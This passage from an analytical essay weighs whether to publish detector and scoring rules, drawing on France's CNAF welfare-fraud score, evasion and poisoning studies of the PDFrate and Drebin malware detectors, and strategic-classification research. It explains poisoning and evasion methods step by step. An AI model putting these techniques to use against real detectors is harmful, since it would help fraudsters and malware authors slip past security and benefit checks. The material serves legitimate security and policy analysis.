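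The model is a logistic regression, the same type of calculation as Chrome's phishing filter, and its score is a probability. A weight is easier to interpret as an odds ratio:

odds ratio = e^weight

A weight of 0.69, for example, gives an odds ratio of about 2, so the variable about doubles the odds of a large overpayment. A household with a 2% probability has odds of 1 to 49. Doubling them to 2 to 49 raises the probability to 3.9%.

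CNAF left out nationality, gender and address to reduce the risk of discrimination. It also left out the results of earlier checks and records of how people use their online accounts. The model includes income, employment, the amounts of several benefits, and whether the household has a child over 19. It combines 17 variables for the months before France introduced pre-filled income declarations with 11 for the months since.

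Most of these are hard to game. A family can't change the age of a child, and few people would give up a job or a benefit to avoid a check. One exception may be a variable that measures how often, and by how much, claimants reduce the income figures already filled in on their declarations. Anyone can stop making such corrections. If corrections raise the score, a cheat might stop making false ones, but that would mean they had stopped cheating. An honest claimant whose pre-filled income is too high, however, might accept a smaller benefit rather than risk a check by correcting it. Publishing this variable's weight could therefore harm honest claimants even if it doesn't help cheats.

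### What the published weights can prove

The organizations make two claims of discrimination, which require different evidence. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a brief to the court, argues that the score discriminates directly if a legally protected characteristic has an odds ratio above 1. Anyone with the weights can verify this. CNAF replies that it needs the same information to calculate benefits. The organizations answer that needing a characteristic to calculate a family's benefits doesn't justify using it to select the family for a check.

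They also claim that the score discriminates indirectly by selecting too many people from protected groups. The weights alone can't prove this, because the result also depends on how common each characteristic is and which characteristics occur together. The evidence comes from a study by CNAF's statistics department, which compared the highest-scoring 5% of claimants with all claimants in 2024. According to La Quadrature du Net, people receiving minimum-income benefit, housing benefit or support for a disabled child were over-represented under both the old and new models.

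CNAF told the court that its own study was not reliable or significant. La Quadrature du Net responds that the study covered every claimant and that the top 5% includes almost everyone the score selects. Score-based checks reached about 1.9% of households in 2021, so the over-representation probably doesn't disappear among the people actually checked. The checks could still be justified, because benefits that depend on a changing income may also produce more errors. Testing this would require comparing overpayment rates between the groups. CNAF acknowledges that its method, by design, targets low-income households more than wealthier ones.

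Yoo (2024) argues in *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI* that outsiders need key information about a model's training data as well as its variables and weights. In the French case, the organizations needed both the weights and the study to answer different questions.

CNAF's new policy has limits too. On 20 January 2026, five days after it published the new code, it was still defending secrecy in a court brief. On 28 January, the organizations asked for the model CNAF had used until the end of 2025, and they had received no answer when they filed their own brief. In *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026), the Syndicat des avocats de France, a lawyers' union in the coalition, says that France's public rights ombudsman had confirmed serious discrimination in October 2025. The case was still before the court in February 2026.

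### Who benefits more from disclosure

The gaming test covers whether people can use what they learn, but not how long a secret would last or how much disclosure helps those defending the system. Swire (2004) takes up these questions in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*. He starts with two contradictory sayings, "there is no security through obscurity" from software experts and "loose lips sink ships" from soldiers, and argues that each can be right in different circumstances.

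Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) describes the model as semi-mathematical because it ranks factors as high or low without giving them numbers. One factor is how much an attacker learns from each attack. If every attempt reveals something, a secret soon loses its value. Surveillance is at the other extreme. The target of a wiretap usually can't tell that anyone is listening, so secrecy helps the listener a great deal.

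Applied to detectors, this factor can point in a different direction from the gaming test.

| Detector | What an attacker learns from each attempt | How easily people can change the features | What published weights would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing filter inside a browser | A lot, because the attacker has a copy | Easily | Little |
| Webmail spam filter | A lot, because the sender can open an account and see what arrives | Easily | Fewer test messages and better disguises |
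| Payment fraud check | Some, but a refusal may cost the attacker an account | Often easily | A lot |
| Benefit score like CNAF's | Little, because a household can't submit many versions of itself | Mostly with difficulty | Little, apart from a few variables |

Publishing the browser filter's weights would do little harm because attackers can find them out anyway. Publishing the benefit score's weights would also do little harm, because claimants mostly couldn't use the information. Those weights would be much harder to work out from outside, especially as CNAF also starts checks at random, after tips or because of inconsistencies in a file, so a claimant who gets a letter can't tell whether the score was the cause. The payment check is the best candidate for secrecy, because its weights are both hard to discover and useful to a fraudster.

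The benefits of disclosure also differ between open-source software and benefit scores. Anyone can repair their own copy of open-source software once a programmer finds a fault, but only the agency can correct a fault that an outsider finds in a benefit score, and it may dispute that the fault exists. Still, the people who gain most from disclosure may be claimants wrongly told to repay money, and a calculation that counts only security would leave them out.

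Swire's later article, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, distinguishes a company's wish to protect its systems from its wish to beat competitors. Operators sometimes combine the two. Cofone and Strandburg report that when Consumers Union, an American consumer group, sought the scoring models of four insurers, the insurers kept them secret by arguing both that the models were trade secrets and that confidentiality was in the public interest. Although a trade secret may deserve protection, its status as a trade secret isn't evidence that customers would game the score.

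### Faults found without publication

People who favour secrecy can reply that outsiders found many of these faults before any operator published its weights. CNAF's own statisticians measured who received high scores, and La Quadrature du Net examined older code years before the new model went online. The researchers who tested an airport scanner bought theirs on eBay. Perhaps operators could get most of the benefits of openness by giving auditors and courts access to a detector without publishing it.

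The French cases also show that such access can be unreliable. CNAF had used its score for 13 years before La Quadrature du Net obtained the code. Journal de l'économie's *France Travail utilise désormais un algorithme pour noter chaque demandeur d'emploi* (2026) says that obtaining it took a long legal battle, and that the code for a similar health-insurance score came out only because officials redacted a document incorrectly. In both cases, the code showed that the agencies were checking single women, disabled people and people on minimum-income benefit more than others. These discoveries did not depend on general publication or come from audits the agencies had arranged.

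A stronger reply is that some features are easy to change. France Travail, the French job agency, is testing a model that picks out unemployed people for checks on whether they are looking for work. The model was trained on 60,000 past checks and uses 26 variables. According to Journal de l'économie, these include level of education, missed appointments and whether the person has a CV online. Someone who isn't looking for work can post a CV in a few minutes. Education can't be improved that quickly, and turning up for appointments is something the agency wants people to do. As of July 2026, the agency hadn't published how the model combines the variables, though the article reveals that having a CV online is one of them.

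Even organizations committed to openness make exceptions for such features. Cofone and Strandburg cite the discussion site Reddit, which published its source code but kept secret the part that disguises vote counts, so that spammers' programs couldn't use it to manipulate the rankings. They prefer to find better features. A software company that selects applicants by the computer magazines they read could look at their grades in programming courses instead. Applicants might still try to get the grades the company wants, but they would have to learn programming to do so. This works only if a better feature exists and the operator can afford to measure it.

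The test also doesn't cover ways of exploiting a rule without changing any feature. Cofone and Strandburg describe Zarsky's argument that if the IRS revealed which groups it concentrates its audits on, people outside those groups would know that they could cheat with little risk. A French household could likewise use the published weights to calculate that its score is low and then hide some income. Random checks partly address this, because they leave every household with some chance of being caught.

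## How much does each piece of knowledge add to an attack?

The danger of publishing part of a detector depends on how well attackers could do without knowing that part. Researchers can measure this by attacking the same detector several times and changing only what the attacker knows. The few who have done this mostly tested malware detectors from the early 2010s and image classifiers. Their results suggest that a list of the detector's features usually helps attackers more than the name of its algorithm does, though there are exceptions.

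### PDFrate: four attackers who all know the features

In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov attacked the public website version of PDFrate, one of the two PDF scanners that EvadeML later defeated. The website reported the percentage of PDFrate's decision trees that classified a file as malicious.

PDFrate measured 202 features, such as a file's size, its number of fonts and the length of its author's name. Its developers had described 135 of them in a technical report. Šrndić and Laskov could change 68 of these by adding text that PDF readers skip but PDFrate reads, though they could only increase 33 of the 68. A separate scanner confirmed that the altered files were still malicious.

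All four simulated attackers knew the 135 published features. They differed in two other respects:

- Some had PDFrate's own training data, about 10,000 files from a public collection. The others used a substitute collection of the same size, gathered from VirusTotal and web searches.
- Some knew that PDFrate was a random forest, a detector in which many decision trees vote, and trained one with the same settings as a surrogate. The others trained a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between harmless and malicious files.

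The attackers used two methods. In a mimicry attack, they gave a malicious file the feature values of a harmless one, tried this with 30 harmless files, and kept the version that did best on their surrogate. In the second method, they followed the surrogate's gradient towards a lower score while keeping the malicious file close to typical harmless files. A random forest has no usable gradient, so only attackers whose surrogate was a support vector machine could use this method.

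Šrndić and Laskov tested 100 malicious files, all but three of which scored 100% before the attacks. An attacker who knew only the features lowered the median score to about 42% with mimicry and 34% with the gradient method. Adding the training data lowered the gradient method's median to 29%. An attacker who knew the features, data and algorithm reached 28% with mimicry, only 6 points lower than the best attack that used the features alone.

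Knowing the algorithm did not help an attacker who lacked the training data. This attacker used a random forest, which ruled out the gradient method, and mimicry lowered the median only to 37%. Ignoring the algorithm and training a support vector machine instead would have worked better.

Attacks prepared on the surrogate support vector machine trained on substitute data still transferred, even though that surrogate classified only 61% of PDFrate's training files correctly.

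The training data also let the attacker predict PDFrate's score. Without it, the attacker's random forest gave the altered files a median score of 18%, but PDFrate gave them 37%. With it, the attacker's copy gave 29% and PDFrate gave 28%. An attacker who can predict the score this closely has less need to send probes that the operator might notice.

Šrndić and Laskov concluded that operators who rely on easily measured features must hide most of what they know about those features. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, since every attacker knew two thirds of the features. It shows that hiding the other third wasn't enough. The experiment was also limited to one detector, which its operator didn't retrain, and 100 files from that detector's training data.

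Attackers also benefited from keeping their own method secret. PDFrate's developers had proposed adding disguised malware to the training data so the detector would learn to recognize it. Šrndić and Laskov tried this on their own copy of the detector. It worked when they disguised the training files the same way the attacker did, but accuracy on the disguised files fell below 10% when the attacker used a different method.

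### StingRay: poisoning a detector with features missing

*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) tested attackers who didn't know all the features, which the PDFrate study didn't do. FAIL stands for features, algorithm, instances (the training examples an attacker has) and leverage (the features the attacker can change).

Their main target was Drebin, a linear detector of malicious Android apps. It checks each app for about 545,000 features, such as the permissions the app requests. The attacker has a malicious app that Drebin flags and wants the next version of Drebin to accept it. StingRay, the poisoning attack they designed for this, works as follows:

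1. The attacker picks a harmless app that resembles the malicious one.
2. The attacker copies about ten of the malicious app's features into it, avoiding the most suspicious ones so that antivirus products will still label it harmless.
3. The attacker adds the altered app to the surrogate's training data and retrains the surrogate.
4. The attacker repeats this until the surrogate accepts the malicious app or the number of altered apps reaches 425, about 0.5% of the training data.

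If the surrogate accepts the malicious app, the attacker releases the altered apps and hopes that Drebin's developers will train on them. The attacker doesn't choose the labels, so Suciu and colleagues submitted more than 19,000 altered apps to VirusTotal to check how they would be labeled. Of these, 89% kept their harmless label.

They then simulated 1,717 attacks for each level of knowledge. Both columns in the table give percentages of all these attempts.

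| What the attacker lacked | Worked on the surrogate | Worked on Drebin |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| The algorithm | 42% | 33% |
| The algorithm's settings | 38% | 35% |
| 90% of the training data | 69% | 27% |
| All the training data, but with half as much similar data | 36% | 29% |
| 40% of the features | 77% | 12% |
| 80% of the features | 79% | 3% |
| The ability to change about 60% of the features | 32% | 32% |

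Not knowing all the features hurt attackers most, and testing on the surrogate didn't reveal the problem. When the attacker didn't know the algorithm, almost four in five of the attacks that worked on the surrogate also worked on Drebin, compared with one in 25 when the attacker knew only a fifth of the features.

An attacker who knew everything but could change only some of the features did about as badly as one who didn't know the algorithm. In another test, Suciu and colleagues attacked a program that predicts which software flaws criminals will exploit. The program uses Twitter posts and entries in vulnerability databases, and the attacker could influence only the posts. Even when the attacker had full knowledge, the StingRay attack succeeded only 6% of the time. An operator could publish features that attackers can't influence, like the database entries, at little risk.

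The results for images were different. Suciu and colleagues poisoned a neural network that recognized objects in small photographs, and hid features by cropping the edges of the pictures the attacker could see. StingRay succeeded 70% of the time with full knowledge, 63% with 39% of each picture hidden, and 71% with 66% hidden. Hiding the network's design or some of its training data also made little difference. The outer parts of a photograph probably contain little that identifies its subject, so attackers didn't need them. The network's software also behaved slightly differently from run to run, so small gaps between these percentages may be random.

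One evasion test used the Jacobian-based saliency map approach against a network that reads handwritten digits. The attack's success rate fell from 80% with full knowledge to between 3% and 7% when the attacker couldn't see the edges of the images. It fell to between 10% and 20% when the attacker's network was smaller than the real one, and to 18% when the attacker had the right design but only 70% of the training data. Most attacks failed when any of this knowledge was missing, which suggests that the method depended too closely on the details of one network.

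### Guessing the features of Drebin

Attackers who don't have a feature list can guess one. In *Quantifying the Impact of Adversarial Evasion Attacks* (2017), Abaid, Kaafar and Jha tested this with evasion attacks on their own copy of Drebin. They simulated eight attackers, one for each combination of knowing or not knowing the features, training data and algorithm.

Attackers without the feature list guessed that the detector used permissions and the requests an app makes to the phone's operating system, because earlier research on malicious apps had used those. Attackers without the training data used a substitute set of 3,862 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,788 malicious ones. Each attacker trained a surrogate, then altered a malicious app by removing the features the surrogate rated most suspicious and adding those it rated most typical of harmless apps. In the most realistic version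 of the test, the attackers couldn't remove features that an app needs to run, such as permissions.

The copy of Drebin caught all 1,010 test apps before the attack. With fewer than 25 changes per app, every attacker who had either the feature list or the training data got all of the apps past the detector. The two attackers who had neither still reduced the detection rate to 12%. Knowing the algorithm made little difference, and one attacker who didn't know it sometimes did slightly better than one who did.

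Drebin therefore missed 88% of malware from an attacker who knew nothing about it, whereas StingRay succeeded only 12% of the time when 40% of Drebin's features were hidden. This may be partly because evasion is easier than poisoning. But the attacker also guessed Drebin's features very well, since Drebin does use permissions and requests to the operating system. Abaid and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't find a substitute list that avoided Drebin's own features, because Drebin extracts almost everything it can from an app. The malicious apps in the substitute data also came from Drebin's original collection.

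Hiding features can protect a detector only if attackers can't easily guess them. An Android app has to declare its permissions, so anyone building a detector would consider using them. Suciu and colleagues give a file's reputation score as an example of a feature a commercial detector might keep secret. An attacker might guess that such a score exists but would have trouble calculating it.

The feature list was more useful when attackers had fewer options. If they could only remove features, an attacker with the training data but not the list reduced detection to 55%, while one with the list but not the data reduced it to less than 30%.

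Abaid and colleagues also replaced Drebin's linear algorithm with others. A random forest still caught at least 78% of the apps altered by an attacker who knew nothing. A neural network's detection rate fell to 23%. Oddly, attackers without training data evaded the neural network more often when they guessed its features than when they knew them. The choice of algorithm thus mattered more than whether the attacker knew which one was used.

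The random forest wasn't necessarily the better detector, though. In an initial comparison on Drebin's data, which contains far more harmless apps than malicious ones, it caught only 4% of the malware. Balancing the data raised this to 50%, which would still be poor for a malware scanner.

Nearly all these attacks changed lists of features rather than working apps. But Abaid and colleagues disguised one real malicious app by hiding 15 features, and it got past their copy of Drebin. They warn that a scanner that watches apps as they run would still see the hidden requests.

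Abaid and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, retraining the detector regularly on a different random selection of features. Attackers who knew the complete list still wouldn't know which features the detector was currently using, so the selection would work more like a cipher's key. Retraining might not help much if a disguise changed enough features to work against most selections.

### Why attacks on a surrogate transfer

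Demontis and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for why imperfect knowledge is often sufficient. An attacker follows the surrogate's gradient, and the attack transfers if the real detector's gradient points in a similar direction. For small changes, or for any size of change if the detector is linear,

effect of the attack ≈ size of the change × length of the real detector's gradient × cosine of the angle between the two gradients

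The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. An attacker with full knowledge always gets a cosine of 1, so the cosine is the fraction of the possible effect that an attacker achieves with a surrogate.

For the toy filter, the gradient is just the list of five weights. Its length is the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(2.0² + 1.5² + 1.0² + 1.2² + 0.8²) = 3.05

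The table uses the formula to compare three senders. It assumes that words can be partly present and that each sender can make a total change of size 1, measured the same way as the gradient's length.

| What the sender knows | Cosine | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| All five weights | 1.00 | 3.05 |
| All five words and whether each raises or lowers the score | 0.95 | 2.91 |
| The exact weights of "prize", "transfer" and "urgent", but not the other two words | 0.88 | 2.69 |

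In the toy filter, knowing roughly how every feature works helps an attacker more than knowing exactly how some of them work. The StingRay results on Drebin follow the same pattern. But the toy filter's weights are all fairly similar in size. If a few were much larger than the rest, as in Lowd and Meek's maximum-entropy filter, a sender who treated every word equally would do much worse, and publishing the weights would help senders more.

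The length of the gradient depends only on the real detector, so a detector whose score changes slowly is harder to attack whatever the attacker knows. Demontis and colleagues tested simpler versions of detectors, which they made by penalizing large weights during training. Each simpler version had a shorter gradient and made fewer mistakes under attack, even against attackers with full knowledge. An operator can use this protection without keeping anything secret, as long as the simpler detector is still accurate enough.

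A very flexible surrogate learns quirks of its own training data, and an attack may exploit a quirk that the real detector doesn't share. Simpler surrogates therefore usually produced evasion attacks that transferred better to the real detector.

Demontis and colleagues tested evasion on handwritten 8s and 9s and on apps from the Drebin collection. In the digit test, they trained the detector on 5,900 images and the attacker's surrogate model on 5,900 different ones. The attacker knew the features but couldn't probe the detector. Attacks made using surrogates trained on only a fifth of the attacker's images transferred to the detector about as well as those made using surrogates trained on all of them.

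Suciu and colleagues' attacks on digits transferred much less well, even when the attacker had most of the real training data. This may be because their saliency map method stops changing an image as soon as the surrogate misclassifies it, so a slightly different detector may still classify it correctly. Demontis and colleagues' attackers used all the change they were allowed to push each image as far past the surrogate's decision boundary as they could. Experiments with attacks that stop just past the boundary may therefore overstate how well secrecy works against attackers who go further.

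For poisoning, the best surrogates were usually about as complex as the real detector. Demontis and colleagues recommend that a poisoner find out how strongly the operator penalizes large weights, a setting that would matter less for evasion. This fits the StingRay test, in which attackers with the wrong settings succeeded 35% of the time instead of 50%.

More knowledge didn't always produce a better attack. Some poisoning attacks prepared on a surrogate did more damage than those prepared on the real detector, because a smoother surrogate's gradient can keep the attacker from getting stuck on a weak attack. No algorithm was always safer than the others. Random forests were easy to fool on digits, where a tiny change to every pixel could affect most of the trees. They were much harder to fool on Android apps, where the attacker could change only a few features, which most trees didn't use.

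### Knowing whether a detector has been hardened

An operator might announce that it has trained a detector to withstand altered items without explaining how. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) measured how much that announcement alone would help an attacker. It tested nine transfer attacks on 181 image classifiers, 89 of which had defences against altered images.

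On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, attacks prepared on an undefended surrogate raised a defended classifier's error rate by an average of 2.5 percentage points. Attacks prepared on a defended surrogate raised it by 8.1 points, or 3.2 times as much, although the surrogate and the target didn't necessarily have the same defence. When the target was undefended, attacks prepared on an undefended surrogate raised its error rate by 71.4 points, compared with 19.3 for those prepared on a defended one.

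The kind of surrogate matters, but an attacker may not need to be told which kind to use. Fenaux and colleagues modelled the choice as a game. In one version, the operator and attacker each choose at the same time whether to use a defended model. In the other, the attacker learns the operator's choice before choosing. With that knowledge, the attacker gained an average of only 0.46 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.33 on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs.

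The average error rates on CIFAR-10 help explain why the gain is so small:

| Attacker's surrogate | Errors of an undefended classifier | Errors of a defended classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 77.4% | 14.8% |
| Defended | 25.3% | 20.4% |

The defended classifier makes fewer mistakes whichever surrogate the attacker uses, so a sensible operator would defend it. The attacker can work this out and use a defended surrogate, so on these averages an announcement would add nothing. The 0.46-point gain comes from calculating the result separately for each attack, and that gain was zero for four of the nine attacks. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine, the gain was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10.

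Fenaux and colleagues conclude that revealing even this much can harm security, but their figures suggest that the harm is usually very small if the attacker reasons well. An attacker who wrongly assumed that the CIFAR-10 classifier was undefended would gain more from an announcement, because switching surrogates would raise the error rate from 14.8% to 20.4%. The study covers only image classifiers and one fact about them, so a spam filter's operator can't conclude from it that publishing a list of words would be equally harmless.

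### Comparing features, data and algorithms

The table collects the experiments that varied the main pieces of knowledge. Higher numbers are better for the attacker, except in the PDFrate row, where lower is better. "Unknown" includes cases where the attacker knew part of the features or data.

| Experiment | Measure | Full knowledge | Algorithm unknown | Training data unknown | Features unknown |
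|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDFrate, evasion (Šrndić and Laskov) | Median score after the attack | 28% | 29% | 37% | Not tested |
| Drebin, evasion (Abaid and colleagues) | Malware that got through | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100%, or 88% if the data was also unknown |
| Drebin, poisoning (Suciu and colleagues) | Successful attacks | 50% | 33–35% | 21–29% | 3–12% |
| Handwritten digits, evasion (Suciu and colleagues) | Successful attacks | 80% | 10–20% | 18–19% | 3–7% |
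| Photographs, poisoning (Suciu and colleagues) | Successful attacks | 70% | 65–67% | 62–69% | 63–71% |

Hiding the features had the largest effect in the two experiments where hiding anything made a big difference. Hiding the algorithm had almost no effect on PDFrate or on evasion of Drebin, and a moderate effect on poisoning Drebin. It protected the digit classifier well, but that attack failed whenever the attacker lacked any piece of knowledge. On this evidence, an operator who reveals only that a detector is a random forest helps attackers little. Revealing the list of features can help them much more if the features are hard to guess and attackers can change them.

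The evidence comes from only a few systems. Both malware detectors are more than ten years old and use features that developers chose by hand. Many newer detectors learn their own features from raw files or text, so there may be no feature list to hide, and attackers already know that the detector reads the file. The image tests may be closer to these newer detectors, but they gave conflicting results.

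None of these experiments measured the value of the weights alone, because an attacker with everything else could rebuild them. Lowd and Meek's word counts come closer to measuring this, but they also include the value of knowing which words were features.

Not knowing which features a detector uses seems to hinder attackers most, and published weights or explanations could tell them, because both normally name the features. An operator who removed the names from the weights would reveal less, unless attackers could recover the names, as Liang and colleagues did with Chrome's phishing filter.

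### Laboratory attackers and real ones

The attackers in these studies were researchers simulating criminals, and in some ways their task was easier than a real criminal's. They could train several surrogates, take as long as they liked and count an attack as successful even if it earned them nothing. Abaid and colleagues' attackers could usually change a feature by editing a number. Suciu and colleagues point out that white-box attacks may not reflect what real attackers can do, because most security detectors are proprietary and many combine known features with secret ones.

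In other ways the simulated attackers were weaker than real ones. Most prepared the whole attack offline, without using probes to improve it. EvadeML, which did use probes, needed only a rough idea of the features. A real attacker who can easily probe the detector may be able to make up for most of what the operator hides, and the differences in the table would then shrink.

Real attackers may also use much simpler methods, such as adding common English words to spam, or text from a harmless program to malware, without calculating a gradient. An attacker who lacks the skill to build a surrogate wouldn't benefit from learning the type of algorithm or getting the training data, but could read a list of words with their weights and pick the most useful ones. Publishing weights could therefore help unskilled attackers more than these experiments suggest, unless someone more skilled already sells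 them an evasion tool.

None of the five studies observed criminals before and after an operator disclosed information about a detector, so they don't show how often this happens. SpamAssassin's developers have dealt with real spammers, but they disagree about how soon published rules stop working. Both sides could be right if only some spammers read the rules.

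## Does hiding the rule reduce total harm?

The experiments so far measured what attackers gain from knowing how a detector works. An operator deciding whether to publish a rule also has to consider honest people, who respond to rules too. The operator can design the rule with those responses in mind. If honest people can't see the rule, they may fail to do what it requires, so hiding it can cause the operator to make more mistakes. Whether this happens depends a lot on who is responding to the rule.

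### Designing a rule that people will respond to

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the problem as a game in which the operator publishes a rule and people then respond to it. Each person makes whatever change benefits them most after accounting for the effort or money it takes, or makes no change if none is worthwhile. The operator knows how much effort or money each change takes, so it can work out how people will respond to each possible rule and choose the rule that will make the fewest mistakes. In the paper's example, a school finds that children from homes with many books do well. If it admits pupils on that basis, parents can buy books that nobody reads.

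Suppose a bank scores loan applicants, and an applicant is creditworthy only if their natural score is 50 or more. Applicants can inflate their scores, for instance by opening extra credit cards, but they will add at most 10 points to get a loan. If the bank publishes a threshold of 50, everyone with a natural score of 40 or more gets a loan. If it publishes a threshold of 60, only applicants with a natural score of 50 or more get one, so the bank makes no mistakes even though everyone knows the rule.

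This accuracy burdens creditworthy applicants with scores between 50 and 60, who have to inflate their scores to get loans they already deserved. The bank's error rate doesn't include that effort, but a count of total harm should.

Hardt and colleagues think earlier models, including Dalvi and colleagues' game between a filter and a spammer, fit such cases badly because they treat one side's gain as the other's loss. When a good student gets into a good college, both benefit. Their own model can still handle attackers, and they tested it on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They first estimated how much a spammer would lose by making each change. Removing a link to malware, for example, would defeat the purpose of the review. Their rule was more accurate than a standard classifier even when the simulated spammers did only a little gaming and the estimates were partly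 wrong.

Finding a good rule is harder when the costs are complicated. Hardt and colleagues give a fast method for cases where each state has its own cost however a person reaches it, as with books. For general costs, they prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this hardness result to the more modest goal of finding a rule that no small adjustment would improve.

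Many operators retrain their detectors after people change their behaviour, instead of planning for the change. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) compares the two approaches in a simulated example chosen to show how badly retraining can go. The standard rule had a squared error of 0.27 when nobody responded to it and 3,961 when people did. Retraining reduced this to 626 and then to 8.4, but took around a thousand rounds to get close to 1.94, the error of a rule that anticipated the response from the start. When the operator retrained only on the latest data, the rule swung back and forth and never settled.

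### The price of opacity

Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution" because rules may become known anyway. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, ask what happens when people have learned a secret rule imperfectly. They define the price of opacity as

price of opacity = error rate when people respond to their guess at the rule − error rate when they respond to the rule itself

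The operator uses the same rule in both cases. If the price is positive, hiding the rule costs the operator accuracy.

Suppose the bank keeps its threshold of 60 secret and applicants try to work it out from their friends' results. The table shows what happens if they all guess 55 or all guess 65.

| Natural score | Threshold known to be 60 | Applicants guess 55 | Applicants guess 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
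| 45 to 50 (not creditworthy) | Make no change, no loan | Rise to 55, no loan | Make no change, no loan |
| 50 to 55 | Rise to 60, get the loan | Rise to 55, no loan | Make no change, no loan |
| 55 to 60 | Rise to 60, get the loan | Make no change, no loan | Rise to 65, get the loan |
| 60 to 65 | Make no change, get the loan | Make no change, get the loan | Rise to 65, get the loan |

Suppose 20% of applicants have natural scores between 50 and 60, spread evenly. If applicants guess that the threshold is 55, the bank's error rate rises from zero to 20%. If they guess 65, it rises only to 10%, but some applicants also inflate scores that were already high enough. A small misunderstanding can cause this many errors because the rule relies on honest applicants to reach the threshold, and many of them stop just short or don't try.

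Ghalme and colleagues used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site, to test what happens when a lender hides its rule. Their simulated applicants could change six features, such as the amount requested and their credit card use, and had to infer the rule from other applicants' results. When applicants had few examples to learn from, hiding the rule raised the lender's error rate by about 9 percentage points. With 4,096 examples, far more than most people could collect, the increase was still about 4 points. When examples were scarce, hiding the rule also led the lender to reject roughly half of the creditworthy applicants it would have approved under a published rule.

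The harm was greatest for people with few contacts on the site. One simulated applicant would have received a loan if she had left her application alone. But almost all the people she could learn from had failed to get loans, so she misjudged the rule, changed her application and did not get the loan.

These results show how hiding the rule can increase errors, but they don't measure a real lender's losses. The study simulated applicants' responses and based the "correct" decisions on Prosper's own credit grades, not on whether borrowers repaid.

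The definition also assumes that the operator designs its rule for people who know it, then hides it. An operator that could predict people's guesses could design the rule around those instead, though Ghalme and colleagues consider this less realistic. And if secrecy worked so well that nobody tried to inflate their score, the bank could use a threshold of 50, make no mistakes and spare honest applicants the effort. Ghalme and colleagues acknowledge that a secret rule designed without considering gaming can sometimes beat the best published one. A positive price of opacity therefore counts against hiding a rule designed for people who know it, but not against every secret rule.

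### When most of the people who respond are attackers

Ghalme and colleagues prove that everyone whose result depends on secrecy is affected in the same direction: they would pass if they knew the rule, and they fail because they don't. Some of these people are honest and some are attackers, so

price of opacity = share of people who are honest and fail because of secrecy − share who are attackers and fail because of secrecy

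Suppose hiding the rule changes the result for 1,000 of 10,000 applicants. If 700 of them are honest and 300 are cheats, the error rate rises by 4 percentage points, and if those numbers are reversed, it falls by 4 points. Ghalme and colleagues also give an example in which hiding the rule lowers the error rate, and continues to do so even as people learn the rule better.

Even without knowing who is honest, an evaluator can sometimes show that hiding the rule increases the error rate. Attackers who would pass under the published rule already count among its errors. Suppose the published rule is wrong about 3 in every 100 people, and secrecy changes the result for 8. At most 3 of those 8 can be attackers, so at least 5 must be honest. Hiding the rule therefore adds at least 2 percentage points to the error rate. In general, hiding the rule increases errors if it changes the result for more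 than twice as many people as the published rule gets wrong.

A spam filter is unlikely to pass this test. Attackers can change words so easily that a published filter would miss a lot of spam, and few honest senders write their emails with the filter in mind. If honest senders make no changes whether or not they know the rule, secrecy can't cause their emails to be blocked. The price of opacity is then zero or negative, and the usual case for secrecy holds. Publishing such a filter needs another justification, such as helping people find faults or contest decisions.

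However, attackers often know more about a secret rule than honest people do. A fraud ring can send thousands of probes and compare the results, while a family applying for one loan has only a few friends to ask. Secrecy then stops honest people more often than attackers, and it can increase total harm even if many applicants are attackers. This is most likely where a determined attacker can easily send many probes but honest people apply only once.

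The price of opacity also gives every mistake equal weight. In the example where secrecy stopped 700 honest applicants and 300 cheats, suppose that wrongly refusing an honest person does €500 of harm and accepting a cheat does €2,000. Secrecy then causes €350,000 of harm and prevents €600,000, so it reduces total harm even though it raises the error rate.

### Revealing part of the rule

An operator can also reveal enough to help honest people without giving attackers all they need. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) describes a model from *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) in which everyone starts with the same beliefs about the rule and the operator releases information gradually. Careful release can let qualified people pass while leaving unqualified people too uncertain to game the rule.

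In an invented case, an approval is worth €600, and an application has four entries that people could change, only one of which affects the decision. Changing an entry costs an honest applicant €200 for paperwork and a cheat €400 for forgery.

- If the operator reveals nothing, each change has a one-in-four chance of working, so it is worth €150 on average. Nobody makes any changes.
- If the operator reveals that one of two particular entries matters, an honest applicant can change both for €400 and be sure of gaining €600. A cheat would have to pay €800 to change both, or €400 for an even chance of €600, so cheats make no changes.
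- If the operator reveals the exact entry, the cheats pay €400 and get through as well.

Partial disclosure works best here, although honest applicants pay €200 more than they would under full disclosure. This result depends on changes costing cheats more than honest applicants. If changes cost cheats less, as they may when attackers have software to make them, the same hint would let in the cheats and leave out the honest applicants.

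Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, study an operator that jointly chooses its rule and how much to reveal about it. They find that full disclosure can benefit the operator but isn't always its best choice. The disclosure that is best for the operator's accuracy may also not be best for honest users, as the extra €200 shows.

Frequent changes to a secret rule can make honest people's guesses worse. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, model people who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past rules. They show that withholding the current rule from such people can make the operator's decisions less accurate. In the bank example, if the threshold rises from 50 to 60, applicants who average the two will aim for 55, the guess that shut out every creditworthy applicant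 between 50 and 60.

### A field experiment in Kenya

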